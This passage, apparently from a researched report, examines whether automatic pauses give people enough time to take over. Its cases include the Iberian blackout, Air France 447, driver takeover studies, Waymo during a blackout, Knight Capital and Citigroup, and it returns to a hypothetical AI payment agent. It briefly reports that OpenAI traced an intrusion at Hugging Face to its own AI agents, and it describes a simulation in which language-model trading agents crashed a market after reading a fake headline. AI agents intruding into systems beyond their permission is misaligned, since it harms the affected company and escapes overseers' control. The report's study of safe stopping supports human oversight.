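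In October 2015, the rail regulator recorded all six of the investigators' recommendations as implemented (Eyles, 2015). A similar incident happened at Clapham Common in May 2023. According to Railway Gazette, about 100 of the train's 500 passengers got out through windows and connecting doors, and staff began opening the side doors only after about four and a half minutes. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) lists a possible failure to fully apply and retain the lessons of Holland Park among the underlying factors.

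A stopped train also has to stay where it is. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. It had seemed to be doing nothing useful, but it was keeping the train safely parked. The air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

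#### Power grids

Protective relays measure the current, voltage or frequency at a power line or generator and disconnect it when a reading is outside set limits. They protect equipment that could take months to replace, but each disconnection changes conditions for everything still connected.

Automatic load shedding cuts power to some districts to keep the rest of the grid running. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles per second. If it fell too far, more generators would disconnect to avoid damage, so relays cut off customers in stages until demand matches supply.

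On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal had the opposite problem, too much voltage, and suffered a blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from an investigation organised by Europe's grid operators, traces the blackout to several factors that reinforced one another. Grid operators can hold voltage down by having generators and large coils absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Many of Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed an amount that depended on their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants did not absorb what the rules required. Staff had to connect the coils by hand, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was in use.

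Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main transmission lines (Portugal allowed 420), so the voltage could rise only a little further before generators would disconnect. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and the next plant disconnected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
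| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula's grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds, too little time for anyone to connect the remaining coils by hand. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

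Load shedding started but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers reduces the load on transmission lines, which raises their voltage, so it may have made the original problem slightly worse.

ENTSO-E found that many plants' protection settings during the blackout broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Stricter settings might have kept some plants connected for longer. But even a setting that is harmless when it disconnects one plant can be dangerous when it disconnects hundreds together. In the flash crash of 2010, automatic pauses inside trading firms had a similar effect, as each firm protected itself and buyers disappeared.

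The disconnections at the border probably helped. The rest of Europe's grid had no disturbance, apart from a very brief one in a small area of southern France. The panel recommended changing generators' protection settings and the automatic defences so that they can deal with fast changes in voltage.

#### Software

Programmers borrowed the idea of the circuit breaker to stop failures from spreading between programs. Suppose an online shop relies on a separate service to calculate delivery times, and that service becomes slow. The shop's unanswered requests pile up. If the shop also retries failed requests, it adds to the load on the slow service, and soon the shop may fail too.

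A software circuit breaker sits between the two programs and has three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after, say, ten failures in a minute, the breaker rejects every request immediately. The shop can show a standard delivery estimate instead.
- **Half-open:** after a waiting period, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it reopens.

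In the half-open state, the breaker restarts carefully, testing the service with a little traffic before sending it everything, and no person has to be involved. This works well when a failed test does almost no harm and success is easy to recognise. It would not suit the company whose payment agent has received forged bank details, because a test payment to the forger would go through without error.

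Large websites also remove faulty servers automatically. A load balancer, which divides requests among many servers, regularly checks each one and stops using any that fail to respond properly. This helps when one server breaks down, but it added to a major outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025.

In its public summary, Amazon traced the outage to a fault in the software that maintained the internet address of one of its databases in Virginia. The fault left the address blank, so other systems could not find the database. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but the systems that start new servers had built up a backlog, and new servers came into use before their network settings had arrived. Although nothing was wrong with these servers, they failed their health checks, then passed, then failed again.

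The load balancers kept removing these servers and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered another automatic response. It took whole groups of servers out of use, leaving the rest to handle more of the traffic. At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers switched off this second response, which brought the healthy servers back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on that afternoon, after the underlying problem was over. Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove in this way.

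### Conditions for a safe stop

The safe state can depend on where the system is and what it is doing. The London alarm therefore checks whether the train is beside a platform. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot safely stand still, so their designers need a safe way to keep them going. A single "stop" instruction is adequate only if stopping is safe in every situation the system is likely to meet.

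Designers also have to decide what must keep running, such as the cooling in a reactor or the loudspeakers on a crowded train. This may be difficult to know in advance, because a part that looks idle may be holding everything else in place, as the locomotive above Lac-Mégantic was. Designers can check by switching parts off one at a time under controlled conditions and seeing what changes. They should test in both normal and unusual conditions, since an emergency stop is most likely to be needed when something is already wrong. Testing Chernobyl's control rods from a normal position would have revealed little about their defect.

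When many machines can disconnect themselves, someone has to consider what happens if they all do so at once. A limit like Amazon's is one solution, but it keeps some machines in service that may be faulty, and a generator that stays connected at too high a voltage may be damaged. Whoever sets the limit is choosing between harm to single machines and harm to the whole system, and the owner of one machine has little reason to make that choice well.

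Finally, the safe state has to last longer than the time people need to decide what to do. At Holland Park it lasted about 100 seconds, until passengers started climbing out, but the driver needed almost four minutes to open the doors. The railway could have closed that gap by deciding faster, or by telling passengers what was happening so that they would wait.

The company with the bill-paying agent could apply all of this fairly cheaply. Its breaker should block new payments and hold those already queued at the bank, but keep the agent's records and the alert to the finance office working. Staff should rehearse a stop on a busy day, with payments half finished, and arrange a way to pay urgent bills by hand so that the rest can wait while someone investigates. But if thousands of companies use the same agent with the same threshold, one faulty update could stop all their payments at once,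 and no single company could prevent that by improving its own breaker.

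## Can people take over in the time a pause gives them?

At Holland Park, the safe state ended before the driver was ready to open the doors, and people are often not ready in time. They can usually take the controls within seconds, but they need much longer to understand what went wrong, and an organisation may need an hour or more to agree on a response. A short pause therefore helps mainly when people have made most of the decision beforehand.

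### Why watching a machine is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who therefore had little to do on most days but had to do the hardest work when the plant was in serious trouble.

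Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. They may also not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

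It is less clear how much drivers' attention fades in the same way. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies of partly automated cars gave mixed results on drivers' workload and on how often they looked away from the road.

A person who takes over also lacks a current picture of the situation. Operators who run a plant by hand remember what they have just done, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do next. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without it.

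The automation may have hidden the problem until the pause. Suppose a cooling system slowly clogs, and the controller opens a valve a little further every hour to compensate. The temperature stays on target and no alarm sounds until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a plant with no spare cooling capacity. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual adjustments like these and fail in an obvious way.

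Bainbridge advised that a machine should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, she argued, the machine must respond reliably on its own, and if it cannot, and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build it. For slower failures, she wrote that operators can gain time with responses practised until automatic. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get so little practice on the job.

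### Air France 447

Some systems cannot shut down, so a person or machine has to stabilise them. Bainbridge gave the example of an aircraft in flight. The crash of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation hands over such a system without stabilising it first.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and the two copilots had to take over at once, at night and near storms.

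The aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the speed readings recovered, about a minute later, if the copilots had kept its nose angle and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The flight computers would normally have prevented this, but that protection had switched off when they lost reliable speed data.

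A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. The warning became misleading because the computers rejected the readings at very low speeds and silenced it, so it came back when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

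French investigators found that the copilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude, which fits Bainbridge's account of skill. The crew also had to act before they had time to understand the situation. The automation could in principle have held the aircraft steady. The pilots' procedure for unreliable speed readings was to set a known nose angle and engine power, and neither setting depends on measured airspeed. If the automation had followed that procedure for the first minute, the crew would have had something like a pause. We can't know whether they would have used it well, and a machine that held the wrong angle could itself cause an accident.

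### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer watches a film or plays a game in a simulated self-driving car. An alarm then sounds because, for example, a broken-down car is blocking the lane. The researchers measure the takeover time, from the alarm until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so people do not always take over as fast as they can.

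Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. A few studies suggest that drivers take over about 1.4 seconds faster when an alarm uses sound or vibration than when it is purely visual.

The average may be optimistic because of the effect of practice. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen within the hour, while the owner of an automated car may go for months without an alarm. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but those drivers were testing the cars and it was their job to watch for trouble.

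An average is also a poor guide to the times of the slowest drivers, who are most likely to run out of time. In simulator tests by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers under no time pressure needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range.

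#### From touching the wheel to driving well

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet know what is happening on the road. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the accident researchers of Germany's insurers, describes a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. These are the times by which 90 percent of the heavily distracted drivers had taken each step:

| Step | Time after the request |
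|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Some of these drivers were therefore in control for several seconds before they had checked their speed or whether a car was behind them.

Drivers take even longer to drive steadily after taking over. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers that came when the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane.

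Hurrying to take over may make people drive less safely. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations could explain both the faster takeovers and the crashes, so this does not prove that hurrying caused the crashes. The evidence on how urgency affects takeover time conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis found longer takeover times after urgent requests.

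Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and divided the warning a car should give into the time a driver needs to take over and a buffer for doing it well. To estimate the buffer, they subtracted the typical takeover time from the warning time recommended by researchers in each of ten experiments. On average, the takeover lasted 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds.

This estimate is probably too low. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so they could not tell whether more time would have helped further. But if the alarm comes well before any visible danger, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

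### Ten seconds, then a stop

Under the UN rule for automated lane keeping, a car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to take over, unlike the Air France autopilot, which disconnected at once. The rule covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. When such a system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. The driver has ten seconds to do so, according to the UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, usually in its own lane.

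Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver to grab the wheel, but distracted drivers in the German experiment needed 12 to 15 seconds to check their mirror and speed. The car can detect where the driver's hands are and where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic.

The fallback protects a driver who has fallen asleep better than one who responds too quickly. The car makes a controlled stop if the driver stays asleep, but it hands over control to a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds, even if that driver is still confused. Stopping is also dangerous because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds, so it has to deal with a sudden obstacle by itself.

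### When hundreds of machines ask at once

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote employee. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee does not take control of the car. One employee can look after many cars as long as the cars need help at different times.

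On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for an employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked well in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

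According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5:00 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

Between noon and 11:00 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though ordinary congestion caused some of them. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Its summary of a March 2026 hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but SFCTA seems to have counted stops as cars.

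A car that waits at a junction is not in a safe state, even though waiting for an answer was the cautious option for each car. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The people trying to clear the streets then faced a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor had more success by phoning Waymo's chief executive, but most people can't do that in an emergency.

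#### The arithmetic of the queue

At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had given worldwide figures of about 70 remote staff on duty and 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars.

A simplified example shows how such a ratio can fail. Suppose 500 cars send requests for help at the same moment, 20 employees are on duty, and each request takes two minutes. The employees answer ten requests a minute, so the last car waits 50 minutes for its answer, and the average wait is 26 minutes.

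Hiring more people is expensive. With twice as many employees, the last car would still wait 26 minutes, and the company would need 250 employees to answer every car within five. Reducing the number of requests would work better. If one employee could mark the whole district as blacked out, and this settled nine in ten requests, the original 20 employees could handle the remaining 50 in six minutes.

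Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a blacked-out region and an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert would be a useful trigger for an automatic pause because it measures the load on staff. A company could stop sending out cars once the expected wait for a response passed, say, three minutes, early enough for cars already on the road to find somewhere to park.

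Advance warning helps but does not remove the problem. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, and Waymo paused the service around 11:00 a.m.

The same arithmetic applies to any group of machines that share a weakness and a support team. If a faulty update stopped the payment agents of 500 companies, and they all called the same 20 engineers, the last company would also wait much longer than the first. Diagnosing a payment fault takes more than two minutes, so the wait would probably last days.

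### How long an organisation takes to decide

A driver can take the wheel without asking permission, but in a company or public agency, getting authority to act can take up much of the decision time.

Suppose the company's payment agent has started paying the forger described earlier, and a circuit breaker pauses it for 15 minutes. The finance office responds as follows:

| Stage | Time taken | Total so far |
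|---|---|---|
| An employee notices the alert | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| They call the supplier and find out that the bank details are forged | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| They reach the finance director, who approves a freeze on the account | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| They get the bank to block the payments | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |

The pause ends after 15 minutes. By then the employee knows about the fraud but is still trying to reach the director, and the agent starts paying the forger again.

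Even an instant diagnosis would leave 21 minutes of other work, so a faster investigation would not be enough. Authorising the employee on duty to freeze an account would help more. It would cut the total to 16 minutes, which is still slightly too long. If the employee could also block the payments with a prepared instruction that took one minute, the total would fall to 12 minutes and the pause would be long enough.

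The company could also make the pause last until somebody ends it. The 31 minutes would then do the company no harm beyond some late payments. A timer makes sense for a stock exchange, where a long closure is itself harmful, but it is a poor choice when the cause of the problem is likely to last longer than the timer.

People can also stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own AI agents four days later. If Hugging Face had waited for a full explanation before acting, the intrusion could have continued for another four days.

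In San Francisco, a partial diagnosis would have been enough. At around 3:00 p.m., Waymo was already calling some cars back because its depots had lost power. It knew about the blackout two hours before the surge in requests, but apparently did not foresee how a large blackout would affect its remote staff. Waymo could have decided to suspend the service then because traffic lights were dark across the city, without knowing why any particular car had stopped.

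### Harm that grows before the stop

A slow decision is much less dangerous after a system has stopped than while it is still running. If harm doubles every *d* minutes while the system runs, a delay of *t* minutes multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose a computer worm has done $1,000 of damage, and the damage doubles every two minutes as infected computers infect others. If people take ten minutes to stop the worm, the damage doubles five times, to $32,000. If they take 31 minutes, as in the example above, it reaches about $46 million.

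With growth like this, stopping the worm two minutes earlier would halve the total damage, however late the stop came. An automatic stop could prevent most of the damage without anyone understanding the attack, provided it halts the spread.

Few real emergencies keep doubling for long. A worm eventually runs out of vulnerable computers. Many faults never double, because doubling requires some way for the problem to multiply, such as infected computers that infect others or AI agents that start more agents. The losses from a throttled payment agent, for example, grow by at most a fixed amount every three minutes, so a ten-minute delay adds only three or four bad payments.

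Slowing the growth can help almost as much as stopping it. If a throttle stretched the worm's doubling time from two minutes to 20, the damage would slightly less than triple in 31 minutes. Throttling could be the better choice for a system that cannot safely stop, such as a hospital network.

The trigger also has to be fast enough. If it checks a total once every ten minutes, the worm might spread 32-fold before the pause begins, even though no person had to approve the pause.

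### Documented pauses and documented decisions

Few sources measure both how long a pause lasted and how long people needed. The cases with figures for both suggest that the time available is often too short:

| Case | Time available | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | 2.7 seconds on average to intervene; 12–15 seconds for most distracted drivers to check mirror and speed |
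| Air France 447 | No pause | The crew had not understood the stall after 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Holland Park train | About 100 seconds before passengers climbed out | Almost 4 minutes to open the doors |
| San Francisco blackout | No safe pause, since waiting cars blocked traffic | About 55 minutes from the surge in requests to the suspension |
| Nuclear reactors in Europe | 30 minutes of automatic protection | 15–30 minutes for plant operators to form a picture before a normal shift |

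The figures in the last row come from different kinds of plant, and the operators were preparing for an ordinary shift. They would probably need longer to understand an accident. Still, 30 minutes is in the right range, unlike the time available in most of the other cases.

The shortest market pauses leave little time for anything but software to respond, but a 15-minute market-wide halt is long enough for people to do familiar tasks. Trading firms can check their cash, cancel old orders and prepare new ones, because their staff have the knowledge and authority to do so. Fifteen minutes may be too short to deal with an unfamiliar fault. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop their own faulty trading software.

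### Preparing for a short pause

People need to know in advance what will happen if they do nothing. An automated car stops if its driver does not respond, while a stock market reopens when the timer runs out. The payment agent should stay stopped if no one responds. Otherwise, the company would be relying on an employee to answer the phone in time.

The person on duty needs authority as well as information, and some decisions are easier to delegate than others. Extending a pause by half an hour usually does little harm, so a company can let almost anyone in the finance office do it. Restarting the agent could let the damage continue, so the company may want someone more senior to approve it. This arrangement also removes much of the time pressure, because the junior employee can extend the pause to give the senior one more time.

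A list of possible responses helps more than a long manual. An employee can choose between extending the pause, resuming with tighter limits and shutting the agent down without a complete diagnosis, but they need to see what tripped the breaker, what the agent did in the last hour, which payments are still waiting and which readings may be wrong. The crew of Air France 447 had plenty of warnings, but these did not give them a clear explanation of the problem.

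People need practice because they may use the procedure only once in several years. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practice in a simulator. The finance office could pay a few bills by hand each week and run a surprise test of the breaker twice a year. People can't rehearse faults they haven't anticipated, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

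Those who depend on the system need a way to reach the people in charge without joining the main queue. San Francisco's dispatchers had a special number for Waymo, but it was overloaded along with everything else. A company can check for this problem beforehand by testing the number during a simulated mass failure, with hundreds of other requests arriving.

Preparation helps least with problems that nobody foresaw. Delegated authority and a short list of responses can cut the time for a familiar decision from 31 minutes to 12, but they do little to speed up the search for an unknown cause. OpenAI's four days of tracing would not have fitted into any pause that now exists in a financial market. For a problem like that, staff need to be able to keep the system stopped and manage without it for as long as the search takes.

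## Why do pauses fail to trip, go unused or restart badly?

Delegated authority and rehearsals help only if the system stops. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when nothing stopped its faulty trading software. Other safeguards have failed because people clicked past them, switched them off or never used them. Some pauses worked, but trading restarted so badly that it soon stopped again.

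### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to Power Peg, a function in Knight's order router that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

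In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new NYSE program for small investors. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

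When trading began, the eighth server kept filling the same customer orders because it no longer tracked how much it had already traded. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

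The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent accidents like this. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must apply hard limits before an order reaches the market. These limits must block duplicate orders, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset amount of credit or capital. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

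Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed. The error arose afterwards, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight capped the prices of orders in the router, but the cap did not cover these orders because they had arrived early for the opening auction.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, even a $200 million limit that could stop orders would have tripped in under a minute and a half. Knight would then have lost about $14 million, if losses were proportional to the size of the positions.

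Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but the monitoring program gave no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire a consultant to review, among other things, whether its firm-wide limits blocked orders automatically. The SEC criticised Knight's earlier repairs as too narrow. In October 2011 one of its desks had quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and lengthened a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

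### Markets where no common halt trips

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices plunged after President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed money, and the exchanges automatically closed their positions as their margin ran out. These forced closures, called liquidations, triggered more liquidations and totaled about $19 billion in a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

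The exchanges had no shared trigger for a pause, and nobody had the authority to halt them all. If one exchange had paused, selling would have continued on the others, the same weakness that slow mode had in 2010. Prices also differed between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so some customers lost positions because of a drop specific to that exchange. Binance later compensated customers and changed how it calculated the price. The change should prevent some needless liquidations, but it does not create a common halt across exchanges.

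A halt that covers every exchange can also miss a crash. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated hundreds of AI agents trading the same stock. They based the agents on the measured decisions of three language models, all of which sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. The American single-stock pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline.

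Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language models prevented the crashes. The simulation is weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen in a real market, especially because each agent sold everything in a single order. But it illustrates the danger of pausing only after prices have stayed at a limit for 15 seconds, since much of the damage may come sooner.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

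On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, a British financial regulator, describes a case in which a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 for each unit. As a result, the field that the trader checked read −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings, which took one click.

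The remaining warnings came from hard limits on individual stocks, which nobody could override and which blocked $248 billion of the order. A second window then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A shorter list of warnings might not have helped, since the trader also missed a single figure that was more than 3,000 times too large.

A hard limit on the order as a whole would have blocked all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none.

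The trading software spread the sales over the day, and its own controls suspended most of the orders as they ran. One control suspended sales of a stock when its price moved past a set threshold. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

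People could still have stopped the sale, but the team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, its members phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the sale had ended.

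The trader noticed a strange figure in another program and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

Citigroup made the main fixes within two weeks. It restored the 5 percent threshold, cut the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for a whole order. The whole-order limit would have stopped this mistake, but it is still almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so other controls have to catch smaller errors. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

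### The brakes that Uber held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified them at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of their earlier movement, so it did not predict that they would walk in front of the car. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

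Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at this point, a delay it called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, and no alarm alerted the operator that it had begun.

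After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

The design relied on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber expected the operator to watch the road for hours with almost nothing else to do, and it had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The system also suppressed braking for only a second, while drivers in experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over after an alarm.

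The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

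After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. It also let its own system brake as hard as its limits allowed when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up near the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, reported in 2017 that only about 3 percent of these unstable approaches end in a go-around.

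A go-around takes fuel and time and requires a sudden climb close to the ground that crews seldom perform. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots who continue usually see their decision confirmed. The foundation recommended criteria that pilots would find more realistic, because crews can no longer tell which approaches are dangerous from a rule they break 97 percent of the time.

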